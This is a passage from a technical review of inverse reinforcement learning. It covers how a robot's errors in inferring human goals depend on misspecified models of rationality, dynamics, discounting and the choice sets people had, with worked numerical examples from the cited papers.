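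The proof chooses this person's behavior to fit the data. They behave as the model predicts unless their goal is one particular θ*, far from the robot's estimate. If their goal is θ*, they are more likely than the model predicts to choose actions within tiny windows around the demonstrated ones. Anyone who knew this would find θ* the best explanation of the data. Because actions are continuous, the windows can be narrow enough to make the divergence arbitrarily small.

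In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, preferring low numbers if θ is near 0 and high numbers if θ is near 1. But a person with θ below 0.001 is a billion times more drawn to a tiny window around the one number the robot observes. If that number is 0.99, the robot infers a θ near 1 when the true θ is near 0. If the window is 10⁻¹² wide, which gives a divergence of about 0.01, the person picks a number inside it only about six times in 10,000. Their other choices fit the model almost perfectly, so with enough of them the robot would correctly infer a low θ. Hong and colleagues concede that the construction is adversarial and that the demonstrations may not be representative of what such a person would do.

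### When the error stays proportional

Their second theorem gives an upper limit on the error, on the condition that the model is *strongly log-concave*. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downward everywhere at a rate of at least c. The limit is

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · D

where D is the KL divergence under the true goal, averaged over the states the person visits.

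With unlimited data, the inferred goal is the θ with the lowest loss, where the loss is the average of −log P(action | θ) over the person's actions. No model can have a loss below the entropy of the person's own behaviour. At the true goal, the robot's model has a loss exactly D above that entropy, so the loss there is at most D higher than at the inferred goal. The loss curves upward at a rate of at least c, so if the two goals are a distance x apart, the loss at the true goal is at least cx²/2 higher. Hence cx²/2 ≤ D, which is the theorem.

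The limit on the squared error is proportional to the divergence D, so the limit on the distance is proportional to √D. Halving that second limit requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

Hong and colleagues explain the condition intuitively as a requirement that once an action has become less attractive as θ rises, it must not become more attractive again. For example, raising the reward for chocolate should never make someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. Their counterexample is a three-by-three grid in which going up from the centre is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6, so a person who goes up could have either a low θ or a high one.

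In the trajectory model of Ziebart and colleagues, when rewards are weighted sums of features and the world is deterministic, c is β² times the variance of the feature totals across the model's predicted trajectories, in the direction where that variance is smallest. If the person almost always does the same thing, the variance is close to zero and the theorem gives only a very loose limit on the error. If some change to the weights has no effect on behaviour, c is zero and the theorem gives no limit.

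The paper also bounds D for a wrong discount factor and for wrong dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead to new states. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the mistake, but the multipliers are very large. With five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the multiplier for dynamics is 2 × 5 × 3 / 0.02² = 75,000. Mistaking a 30 percent chance of slipping for 29 percent then allows D to be as high as 1,500, when even 10 would be a very poor fit. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how large the error actually is.

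### The gridworld and the lunar lander

Those numbers come from the paper's first test, on three grids of eight by four squares. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 3, stopping at a waypoint earned 1, and lava trapped the agent and earned nothing. Moves went astray 30 percent of the time. The robot had to infer the goal's reward from 64 candidate values between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, which made them too keen on the distant goal. Others were short-sighted and preferred the waypoint. The researchers computed how often each simulated person would visit every state, so sampling noise did not affect the results.

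On all three grids, small divergences accompanied small errors in the inferred value, and the errors grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The same mistake about slipping caused a much larger error on one grid than on the others, but it also caused a larger divergence there. A wrong belief about the world therefore distorts the inferred value to the extent that it changes what people do.

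The second test used Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The robot had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations. The simulated pilots either misjudged how strongly the engines push the craft sideways or had not finished learning to fly. The results showed the same pattern as on the grids.

Ten real people then played a version with simplified controls. They tended to neglect gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate these players and treated its behaviour as the true human behaviour. They gave the robot a model of the human that mixed this network with a near-optimal pilot, and raised the network's share step by step. The error in the inferred position fell as that share rose, with no sign that a small mismatch could produce a very large error.

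The error had to be zero at the end of that scale, where the robot's model exactly matched the behaviour it was explaining, so the informative result is that the error never spiked along the way. The tests were also easy in one respect, because the robot only had to infer a single number, which leaves little room for two different goals to produce the same behaviour.

### Which mistakes each model tolerates

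In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) allow any reward function. They assume unlimited data and a robot that picks a reward function that reproduces the person's behaviour exactly under its model. They work out how people can differ from the model without misleading the robot. The inferred reward function is right in a weak sense if it has the same best policies as the true one, and in a strong sense if it ranks all policies in the same order.

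The first of three models assumes that people act optimally, and the second that they follow the Boltzmann rule for each action. The third, *maximum causal entropy*, assumes that people maximize their reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random. The Boltzmann model values an action as if the person would behave perfectly afterwards, whereas maximum causal entropy accounts for randomness in the person's later choices. It can explain why a traveller takes a slow direct train when a route with several connections would be slightly faster if nothing went wrong.

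| Assumed model | People for whom the robot finds the right best policies | People for whom it also ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Only those who fit the model exactly and use every optimal action | None |
| Boltzmann | Anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Those who follow the Boltzmann rule, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | A set with no simple description | Those who fit the model, with any weight on randomness |

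Like any method that assumes the person never errs, the optimal model can infer the wrong goal from a single mistake. A habit can have the same effect, because if two actions are equally good and the person only ever takes one, the robot infers that the other is worse.

Under the Boltzmann model, the robot infers how valuable actions are from how often the person takes them. Suppose a person takes three actions 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. With β = 1, the robot infers that the second is worth 0.51 less than the first and the third 0.92 less. Both numbers could be badly wrong, but the robot still ranks the best action first as long as the person takes it most often. This is an advantage over assuming that the person always acts perfectly. With unlimited data, a wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the rewards.

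### Wrong dynamics and wrong discounting

None of the three models tolerates any error in the discount factor or the dynamics. For example, potential shaping can add a gain of 95 now and a loss of 100 one step later to a reward function. With a discount factor of 0.95, these cancel exactly, so a robot that assumes 0.95 can't tell whether the person's reward function contains such a pair. If the right factor is 0.94, the pair is worth 95 − 94 = 1, and a thousand such pairs are worth 1,000. The robot has to choose, without help from the data, between reward functions that are equivalent in its model but different in reality.

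Skalse and Abate (2024) give an example involving dynamics in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. On a slippery grid, an agent that tries to go right ends up to the right, the upper right or the lower right with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 for each outcome, and another could give −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so if moves to the left earn the negatives of these amounts, going right is optimal under both functions. On dry ground, where the agent goes exactly where it intends, going right is optimal under the first function and going left is optimal under the second.

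If a robot keeps using the same wrong model, its behaviour may never reveal the error. It picked its reward function to reproduce the person's behaviour under that model, so it will go on doing roughly what the person did. The reward function causes problems when someone corrects the model or moves the robot to a new place.

The 2023 paper required the best policies to be exactly right, and left open whether a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct result. The 2024 paper addresses this with a measure of the distance between two reward functions. The measure removes from both functions everything that potential shaping or a redistribution between outcomes could change, scales them to the same length, and compares what is left. The distance is 0 if the functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. For most pairs it is close to 0.5, which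 means the rankings are roughly unrelated. A small distance guarantees low regret relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

By this measure, even the slightest error in the discount factor or the dynamics can leave the inferred reward function about 0.5 or more from the truth. This is because two reward functions with nearly opposite rankings can predict the same behaviour in the robot's model, and the true function must be at least half as far from one of them as they are from each other. If the robot picks that one, its answer is no better than a random guess.

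Skalse and Abate also prove that in every model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy, a small disturbance of the person's behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose one action is worth 0.001 and the other −0.001. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the person picks the better one 50.05 percent of the time, so a disturbance of a tenth of a percentage point is enough to do this. Ruling out small reward functions doesn't help, because a large one can consist almost entirely of potential shaping, which has no effect on behaviour, plus a tiny part that affects it.

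Much behavioural research suggests that people discount *hyperbolically* rather than by a constant factor, so that a delay matters a lot at first and less and less afterwards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, find that such people's behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the right optimal policy.

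### Why the two groups disagree

The theorems don't contradict each other, because the groups mean different things by a large error. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object that, by this measure, rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are very close to their exact opposites, while multiplying a reward function by 100 produces a large distance without changing any decision. The objection is sound in general but weaker in the gridworld, where the waypoint's fixed value of 1 makes the scale meaningful. Under Skalse and Abate's own measure, however, a mistake about someone who barely cares counts as much as a mistake about someone who cares a great deal. In the example with a reversed preference, the distance is the largest possible, yet the person loses only 0.002 per choice.

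Ambiguity about which reward function fits the data matters more than an error in the assumed optimum. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits best. This follows from their assumption of strong log-concavity, because the log-likelihood has no curvature along a change in reward that doesn't affect behaviour. Skalse and Abate object that several reward functions fit equally well in most real cases, and that nobody has shown how often log-concavity holds. In Skalse and Abate's theorems, the robot may pick any function that fits, including one with gains and losses in the thousands that almost cancel.

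A robot with a sensible prior would not choose such a function. Suppose potential shaping can change the value of each state by at most 10. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94, the hidden part of the reward can then change a trajectory's total by at most 0.01 × 10 / (1 − 0.94), or about 1.7, apart from a constant that depends only on the starting state. This limit shrinks in proportion to the error in the discount factor, much as Hong and colleagues would predict, but 1.7 is still significant when the options differ by 1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of possible reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the set still includes the true one.

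They also require a guarantee for every possible reward function, so a single bad case breaks it. The optimistic theorem averages over demonstrations and over the states people visit. An average is more relevant to a designer who wants to know how a household robot will usually perform. The worst case matters if a powerful system will search for whatever scores highest under the inferred reward, because the search can find places where that reward is wrong.

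The groups largely agree that performance in new environments can't be guaranteed in general. Hong and colleagues chose to compare parameters because some new environment can always amplify a small disagreement between reward functions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that, for the standard models, ambiguity about the reward function does no harm in the environment where the robot learned, but prevents any guarantee elsewhere, even if the model of the person is perfect.

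Some later papers accept the pessimistic result and change the task. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) responds to it by learning from data how behaviour maps to rewards, instead of assuming a model of behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) keeps an assumed model but separates two errors. If the robot's functions are too simple to represent the person's behaviour, the paper bounds the resulting error. If the person decides differently from the model, the robot still gets a well-defined reward function, but it might not be the person's.

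### Learning in several worlds

A demonstration on dry ground would distinguish the two reward functions from the slippery grid, because there they would send the person in opposite directions. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the robot choose the environment for the next demonstration. The robot estimates how strongly behaviour in each environment would respond to changes in the reward, and picks the one where a demonstration would most reduce its uncertainty. This sensitivity is the same curvature that log-concavity concerns.

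Villin and colleagues' bound on the regret in a new environment has two parts. The first shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second comes from aspects of the reward that affect behaviour there but in none of the environments the robot learned from, and no number of demonstrations reduces it. If the person doesn't fit the model, for example because the robot assumes the wrong β, the bound gains a further error proportional to how far the person's behaviour falls short of optimal. This result is closer to the optimistic view, but it still includes error from ambiguity about the reward. Villin and colleagues can obtain it because they limit the size of the reward weights and measure regret in absolute terms.

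In simulations with ten training environments and 100 demonstrations, the worst regret was measured across 1,000 new environments. When the training environments all differed from one another by about the same amount, the worst regret was 0.18 after learning from a single one, 0.032 after cycling through all ten, and 0.029 after choosing among them. When the differences were uneven, the figures were 0.24, 0.20 and 0.14, so choosing well mattered more.

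In another test, the robot often asked for demonstrations in mazes that had no solution. Because no goal could be reached, the simulated person wandered at random, which showed that all the reachable squares were equally rewarding. The simulated people followed the assumed model exactly, so the experiments don't test the claim about people who depart from it.

Robots also have to learn the dynamics, and often can't observe the full state of the world. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a robot that estimates the hidden state from what it observes and then learns a reward from pairwise comparisons. Their bound on the error in the reward has one part that shrinks with more comparisons and another that comes from the wrong dynamics. As with the planner's errors, more feedback doesn't remove the second part.

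The robot's estimate of the state picks up a new error at every step, so the bound holds only if old errors fade quickly enough. The condition is

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

Here κ_P is the smallest overlap between the distributions of next states when the robot takes the same action from two different states, and κ_Φ is the same quantity for observations. The accumulated error is at most twice the error of one step if α is 0.5, and at most ten times if α is 0.9.

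This condition is hard to meet. If some pair of states never produces the same observation, κ_Φ is zero and κ_P has to exceed 0.75, which means the robot's next position can depend only weakly on its current one. In a gridworld, two distant squares have no next square in common, so κ_P is zero and the condition fails no matter how small the error in the dynamics is.

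## What if the best feedback was never open to the person?

A robot can correctly work out the best feedback for every goal and still infer the wrong goal, because the person may not have been able to give that feedback. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) imagine a shopper buying peanuts. The shop sells a cheap pack with dull packaging and extra peanuts, and an expensive pack with flashy packaging. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

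Suppose the shop also sells a gift tin that is even flashier and worse value. The robot considers two goals.

| Option | Score if the shopper wants value | Score if the shopper wants flashy packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pack | 4 | 0 |
| Flashy pack | 2 | 2 |
| Gift tin | 0 | 4 |

The shopper wants value, the priors are equal and β = 1. If the shopper noticed only the flashy pack, buying it reveals nothing about their goal, so the probability that they want value should stay at 50 percent. A robot that assumes they also saw the plain pack lowers that probability to 12 percent.

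Now suppose they noticed the flashy pack and the tin, and bought the flashy pack because it was better value.

| What the robot assumes they noticed | Probability that they want value |
|---|---|
| Flashy pack and tin (correct) | 88% |
| All three | 50% |
| Plain pack and flashy pack | 12% |

The same purchase supports opposite conclusions, depending on what the robot thinks the shopper turned down.

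### Five kinds of mistake

Freedman and colleagues call this *choice set misspecification* and classify it in two ways. The first is whether the truly best option across the person's set and the robot's assumed set was open to the person. The second is whether the robot's assumed set is smaller than the person's real set, larger, or partly overlapping with it. They leave out cases where the person does something outside the robot's set, since the robot would notice at once and could fall back on a safe default.

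They then measured how much each kind of mistake matters on four 20-by-20 grids, with lava of varying intensity and a goal in one corner. The robot knew the reward for reaching the goal but had to infer the weights on lava and on each extra time step. For each kind of mistake and each grid, they drew six random pairs of choice sets from the paths that are optimal under at least one reward function. A simulated person demonstrated the best path in their set. Regret is the true reward the robot lost by interpreting that path with the wrong choice set instead of the right one, so it is negative when the mistake helps.

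| Class | Best option open to the person? | Robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Smaller | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Larger | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Larger | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Partly overlapping | 2.059 |

(There is no B1, because a robot whose set lies inside the person's can't be thinking of an option the person lacked.)

The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong choice set usually didn't change the robot's plan enough to matter. Rare, very bad cases caused the damage, nearly all of it when the best option was unavailable to the person and the sets only partly overlapped. Mean regret in that class was 2.059, nine times that of the next worst class. That ratio is fragile because each mean comes from 24 results, and a single result of 24.7 accounts for half of the 2.059. Without it, the mean would be about 1.07,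 still almost five times that of the next worst class.

Partial overlap is so harmful because the person's choice can then be the worst option in the robot's set. In one of the paper's examples, the person can choose between two poor paths and takes the one with slightly less lava. A robot whose set includes both paths, plus better ones, correctly infers that the person dislikes lava. But it wrongly infers that they like long paths, because it thinks they could have taken shorter ones with the same amount of lava. If the robot's set leaves out the path the person rejected, the chosen path is both the longest and the one with the most lava. The robot then concludes that the person wants lava and delay, which is the opposite of the truth. The same thing happens in the last row of the peanut example, where the robot doesn't know about the tin. A larger set protects against this only if the person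 had at least two options, so it doesn't help with the shopper who noticed a single pack.

Freedman and colleagues admit that random choice sets are not realistic, so they also tried a bias that people might really have. On a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, because "goal" can also mean "end". The robot treated the goal as just one feature among several. The best path avoided lava and never reached the goal, so the person didn't consider it and instead demonstrated a long path through lava. The robot's choice set differed from the person's by that one path, and the regret was 0.666.

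### When the mistakes cancel out

The mean regrets of 0.04 and −0.04 in the table are equal in size and opposite in sign. Freedman and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why. It applies when a person would give the same feedback c whether their choice set was X or Y. R(X, c) denotes the true reward earned by a robot that interprets c as a choice from X.

1. If the person has X and the robot assumes Y, the regret is R(X, c) − R(Y, c).
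2. If the person has Y and the robot assumes X, the regret is R(Y, c) − R(X, c), which is the same number with the opposite sign.
3. If the two situations are equally likely, they cancel, and the average regret over all such pairs is zero.

In all three A classes, both sets contain the best option, so a person who never errs gives the same feedback with either set, as the theorem requires. Swapping the sets turns a robot that assumes too few options into one that assumes too many. Swapping sets that partially overlap produces another partial overlap, which is why the A3 mean is also close to zero.

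Real errors rarely have this symmetry. Most robots are programmed to assume that a person could have demonstrated any trajectory the robot can execute, so they overestimate the choice set far more often than they underestimate it. The proof also fails if the person sometimes errs, because how often they pick c then depends on the other options. When the best option is unavailable to the person, giving them the robot's set would change what they choose.

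### Is it safer to assume too many options or too few?

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large set. Assuming too many options was slightly helpful when the best one was open to the person, and a large set makes the disastrous partial overlap less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend erring towards a small one. In their example, a person steering a robot arm with a joystick wants to carry a cup of coffee upright, but can't avoid spilling at least three quarters of it. A robot that assumes they could have spilled none will infer that they wanted to spill it.

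Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, when people never err, a robot that assumes too many options can rule out the true goal, while one that assumes too few will at worst learn nothing. The best option in a set is also the best in any smaller set that still contains it, so assuming too few never rules out the true goal. The guarantee is weaker for people who do err. In the garden example, leaving out the shortcut across the beds put the wrong goal slightly ahead, at 57 percent.

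The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because the effect depends on which options the robot adds. If the robot starts from the plain pack and the flashy pack, adding the tin raises its belief in the right goal from 12 to 50 percent, because the shopper did turn down the tin. If it starts from the correct set, adding the plain pack lowers that belief from 88 to 50 percent. The advice to assume a large set doesn't account for this second effect, in which adding an option better than anything the person had moves the robot from a harmless class into a harmful one.

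Jonnavittula and Losey found in simulations that robots that assumed too many options were overconfident, while Freedman and colleagues found that such robots tended to be underconfident. Both can happen in the garden example. Adding the shortcut to the other two routes makes the robot far more confident that the person wants to spare the flowers. Adding the detour makes it slightly less confident, because the detour is nearly as good as the chosen path under that goal.

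Jonnavittula and Losey's robot builds its choice set from the person's own demonstrations, adding versions with small random changes, fewer joystick inputs or steadier inputs. These alternatives usually spill more coffee than the person did, so the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright. Waiting for the person to reveal their limits would take too long, because someone with β = 5 who can either tilt the cup or flip it over has at most a 29 percent chance of flipping it at least once in 50 demonstrations.

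Ten students used a two-axis joystick to teach a seven-joint arm three tasks. The robot inferred their goals more accurately, and with less regret, than one that assumed they could demonstrate anything or one that considered only random changes. But in all three tasks, people fell short because of the controls. The study didn't include anyone who could have kept the cup upright but chose not to, and this robot would probably infer that person's goal incorrectly.

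Another approach is to learn only where the person was heading. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) consider skilled people whose joystick moves a robot arm along only a few axes at a time. Their robot scores each state in a demonstration, with later states scoring higher, and then earns reward for reaching higher-scoring states, whatever actions it uses. When an unfamiliar state lies between two that it can score confidently, it interpolates between their scores. A real arm trained this way finished a pick-and-place task in 12 seconds, while one that copied the demonstrations took 100. The method works because the person reaches the right goal despite the controls. If every demonstration spilled some coffee, the robot wouldn't learn that coffee should stay in the cup.

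### Options that are nearly the same

Even if a robot lists only options that were open to the person, it can still make mistakes by counting near-copies separately. Suppose one path passes an obstacle on the left and nine almost identical paths pass it on the right, and all ten are equally good. The Boltzmann rule gives each path a 10 percent probability, so it predicts that people will go left 10 percent of the time. With one path on each side, it would predict that they go left 50 percent of the time.

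This also distorts inference. Suppose a person goes left, and the robot compares two hypotheses: they prefer the left by 2 points, or they don't care. With one path on each side and β = 1, the probability of going left is 0.88 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second, so the evidence favours a preference by 1.8 to 1. With nine paths on the right, the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.1, and the evidence rises to 4.5 to 1. If the person instead takes one of the nine right-hand paths, the evidence for an equally strong preference for the right is only 1.1 to 1. So the robot learns too much from unusual demonstrations and too little from ones that resemble many alternatives.

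Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for this by dividing each path's weight by its total similarity to all the paths, itself included. With β = 1:

P(ξ | θ) is proportional to exp(R(ξ, θ)) / (sum of s(ξ, ξ′) over all paths ξ′)

The similarity s is highest when two paths have the same features and falls along a bell curve as their features differ more. If s is 1 for identical paths and 0 for paths on opposite sides, we divide the left path's weight by 1 and each right-hand path's weight by 9, so each side gets 50 percent again.

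In a test of the similarity model, people chose paths in a browser. With one good path on each side, 47.5 percent of participants went left. Another group of 37 saw the same left path and three similar ones on the right, and 41 percent went left. The Boltzmann rule had predicted 23 percent for this group, which was significantly different from the result. The similarity model had predicted 47.5 percent, which was not significantly different. The study was too small to show that the similarity model is accurate, but its prediction was clearly closer than the Boltzmann rule's.

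The benefits for inference are less certain. When Bobu and colleagues simulated people, each model inferred goals best from those who followed it. They then collected demonstrations from twelve people on a robot arm and computed the normalizer with different random samples of alternative paths. In a task where people steered the arm away from a laptop, the similarity model gave more consistent answers from a single demonstration when the samples contained 100 paths or fewer. With all twelve demonstrations, the Boltzmann rule was more consistent. The people's true preferences were unknown, so neither result shows which model was more accurate.

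The correction also depends on the features. If the robot's only feature is path length, all ten paths look identical, every weight is divided by 10, and the prediction goes back to 10 and 90 percent.

Copies of an option don't change the maximum, so normalizing by it avoids the problem without a similarity measure. Someone who goes left has a shortfall of 0 if they don't care and 2 if they prefer the right by 2 points, whether there is one path on the right or nine. But the shortfall is also 0 if they prefer the left, so this method can't favour that preference over indifference. It also doesn't protect against options that were never open to the person, since a single imaginary option can set the maximum.

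Duplicates affect comparisons too, even though each choice has only two options, because developers fit a single reward function to comparisons among many answers. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) builds on an earlier result that the standard method ranks answers by their average win rate. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer answer A to B, 60 percent prefer A to C, and 75 percent prefer B to C. A's average win rate is 60 percent and B's is 57.5 percent. If we add a paraphrase of C, A's average stays the same but B's rises to 63.3 percent, so B now ranks first though nobody changed their mind. This can happen because people disagree. If they all shared one reward function and followed the Bradley–Terry rule, enough comparisons would recover it with or without the copies.

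Procaccia and colleagues give less weight to answers that resemble others, and prove that near-copies then have little effect on the learned rewards. They also ran a test on one prompt, with language models as the judges. Adding near-copies changed the rewards much more under the standard method than under theirs.

### Finding out what the person considered

Economists have long faced the same problem, since they see what people buy but not what they considered. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) assumes only that each person considered at least some minimum number of options. If a shop has five options and everyone considers at least three, each person's purchase must be among their own top three, because they can have overlooked at most two better options. This usually leaves a range of possible preferences instead of a single estimate.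 Applied to car insurance, the method showed that more than three in four households must have considered only some of the available deductibles for their choices to make sense under the model. Assuming that people considered everything is therefore a serious error even when there are few options.

*Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) goes further and uses ordinary choice data to recover how often people consider each set of options, but it needs stronger assumptions about how they come to consider those sets. In its data, what people considered changed with the effort needed to consider the options, while their preferences appeared to stay the same.

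A robot can also jointly infer the person's goal and what they noticed. In the peanut example without the tin, suppose the robot gives an even chance that the shopper overlooked the plain pack. After the shopper buys the flashy pack, the probability that they want value is 37 percent. It would be 12 percent if the robot were sure they had seen both packs. If they later find the two packs side by side and buy the plain one, the probability rises to 81 percent. A robot that assumes they saw both packs each time would treat the purchases as contradictory and end at 50 percent.

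Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues tested this idea in three mazes in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023). A simulated person preferred a pink goal to a yellow one but hadn't noticed that some walls had gaps. Only one maze had a route to the pink goal that didn't use a gap. An algorithm that inferred only rewards concluded with high confidence that the person preferred yellow, while one that also inferred whether the person had noticed the gaps identified the preference for pink. Of 100 people who watched the same paths, 70 percent correctly inferred this preference, and at least 98 percent were right in the easier scenarios. The researchers specified in advance that the gaps were what a person might miss, but a real environment contains far more things to overlook.

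*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the reward is known and infers what a driver tends to overlook. In one test, a simulated driver often failed to notice ice. Standard inverse reinforcement learning could not reproduce this driver's behaviour, even with extra rewards for driving on ice and adjustable levels of error and discounting. The new method recovered simulated drivers' attentional biases from 12 minutes of driving in scenes from real traffic. The researchers have not yet tested it on human drivers or inferred rewards and attention together.

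People can miss the difference between two options even in a comparison, where both are on the screen. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) points out that an even split of votes could mean that two answers are about equally good or that one has a flaw few people notice. Xing proves that no number of votes is enough by itself to distinguish these cases. Rewards fitted to the votes can rank answers wrongly even when a majority picks the better answer in every pair. This happens in an example where people see very clearly that the second-best answer beats the worst one, but barely notice that the best answer beats either.

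The robot can also ask the person about what it is unsure of. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who carries a cup past a laptop at a different distance each time. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot looks for features that vary about as much as they would if the demonstrator ignored them. It then tells the person, for example, that it is unsure how to handle distance to the laptop, and requests more demonstrations that take this into account. In simulations and with people teaching a real arm, this method recovered rewards better than asking random questions or simply collecting more demonstrations.

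The question works by drawing the person's attention to something they may have neglected, so it can't help someone whose joystick prevents them from doing better. Freedman and colleagues suggested that a robot could check its assumed choice set with the person directly, but left this to future work.

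## What if the person is less rational than assumed, and can that be learned?

A robot that knows exactly which options a person had can still misread their choice, because it must also assume how reliably they pick the better ones. The rationality coefficient β sets how much a goal's likelihood drops when the feedback falls short of the best possible under that goal. If someone's feedback falls short by 1 under their true goal, the factor exp(−β · shortfall) in that goal's likelihood is 0.37 when the robot assumes a β of 1, and 0.000045 when it assumes 10. The full normalizer can only lower the likelihood further. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) conclude in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true goal shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows.

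### Is it worse to trust people too much or too little?

Suppose a person compares two options. Under goal A the first option is better by 1, and under goal B the second is better by 1. The robot starts with a probability of 50 percent for each goal. If it assumes a β of 1, one answer raises the probability of the goal it supports to 73 percent. If it assumes a β of 10, the same answer raises it to 99.995 percent. But a person whose real β is 1 picks the wrong option 27 percent of the time.

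We can score the robot's belief by its *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true goal. Lower is better, and a robot that ignored the answer would score 0.69. The average scores are:

| Person's real β | Robot assumes 1 | Robot assumes 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 2.69 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.0005 |

Overestimating β tenfold adds 2.1 to the loss, while underestimating it tenfold adds only 0.3. A robot that greatly overestimates a careless person's β also does far worse than one that learns nothing.

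Ghosal and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulations and recommend guessing low when β is uncertain. They argue that a low guess does no harm with a person who never errs, because the true reward function still fits the feedback as well as any other. But their proof leaves out the normalizer, and the claim isn't true in general. In the garden, a person who wants to spare the flowers takes the gravel path, which has a probability of 67 percent under goal 2 at β = 1. A rival goal that scores the three routes 2, 0 and 0 gives the gravel path 79 percent, so the robot would favour the rival, even though it rates the detour no better than driving over the beds. Underestimating β biases the robot towards goals that score the person's choice well above the alternatives.

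### Measuring β

Ghosal and colleagues measure β by asking people for feedback on a calibration reward function and choosing the β that makes the feedback most probable. Suppose a person answers twenty questions, each offering two options whose rewards differ by 1. If they pick the better option fifteen times, the estimate is log(15/5), or about 1.1. If they pick it all twenty times, the estimate is infinite. A designer should therefore cap the estimate, since a later mistake would otherwise rule out the true goal.

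In the simulations, people moved around grids of coloured cells, and the robot had to infer what each colour was worth from a set of 1,000 candidate reward functions. The simulated people gave five pieces of feedback (demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops) on each of four calibration rewards, then five on the unknown reward. When the feedback was poor, a robot with a fitted β had much lower regret than one that assumed a β of 1, and did about as well as one that knew the true β.

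The robot may need a separate β for each type of feedback, since someone who steers badly can still recognize good driving. These differences affect which questions it should ask. Ghosal and colleagues found that even with the same β for every type, demonstrations were the most informative when people were careful and comparisons when they were careless. A careless demonstrator picks almost at random from a huge set of options, most of which reveal little about the goal, whereas the robot can choose two options that are informative to compare. The advice to start with demonstrations and fine-tune with comparisons therefore holds only when people are fairly careful.

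In one simulation, the real β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for emergency stops and 10 for comparisons. A robot that assumed 1 for every type underrated comparisons, so knowing the real values mattered a lot for choosing questions. In another simulation, every type of feedback was less reliable than the robot assumed, and knowing the real values mattered a lot for interpreting people's answers.

Seven people then gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The demonstration controls were deliberately slippery. For each reward function, the robot fitted β to the person's feedback on the other four. This improved inference from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose which type of feedback to request. The sample was very small, and the method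 needs people who can give feedback according to a reward function they are assigned. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that a robot could instead estimate β while inferring an unknown reward, but did not test this.

### Mistakes with a pattern

Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many choices, but a bias pushes choices in the same direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. We recognize this as the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. The Boltzmann rule doesn't include this tendency, so it gives a robot no reason to prefer this explanation to the opposite one, that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

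Ghosal and colleagues tested whether fitting β could make up for three biases. Some simulated people were short-sighted, some cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic about chance events. Fitting β lowered regret for the first two biases and made no difference for the third. The best β for a short-sighted person was nearly the same whatever their goal, so a fitted β also worked for new goals, but the best β for an optimist varied from goal to goal.

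Even where fitting helped, a robot with an exact model of the bias often did much better. Fitting people's behaviour well also didn't guarantee inferring the right reward function. When people were so short-sighted that a reward one step away counted for only a tenth as much, the Boltzmann rule could match their behaviour closely, but about equally well with any of the reward functions.

### When an irrational person teaches more

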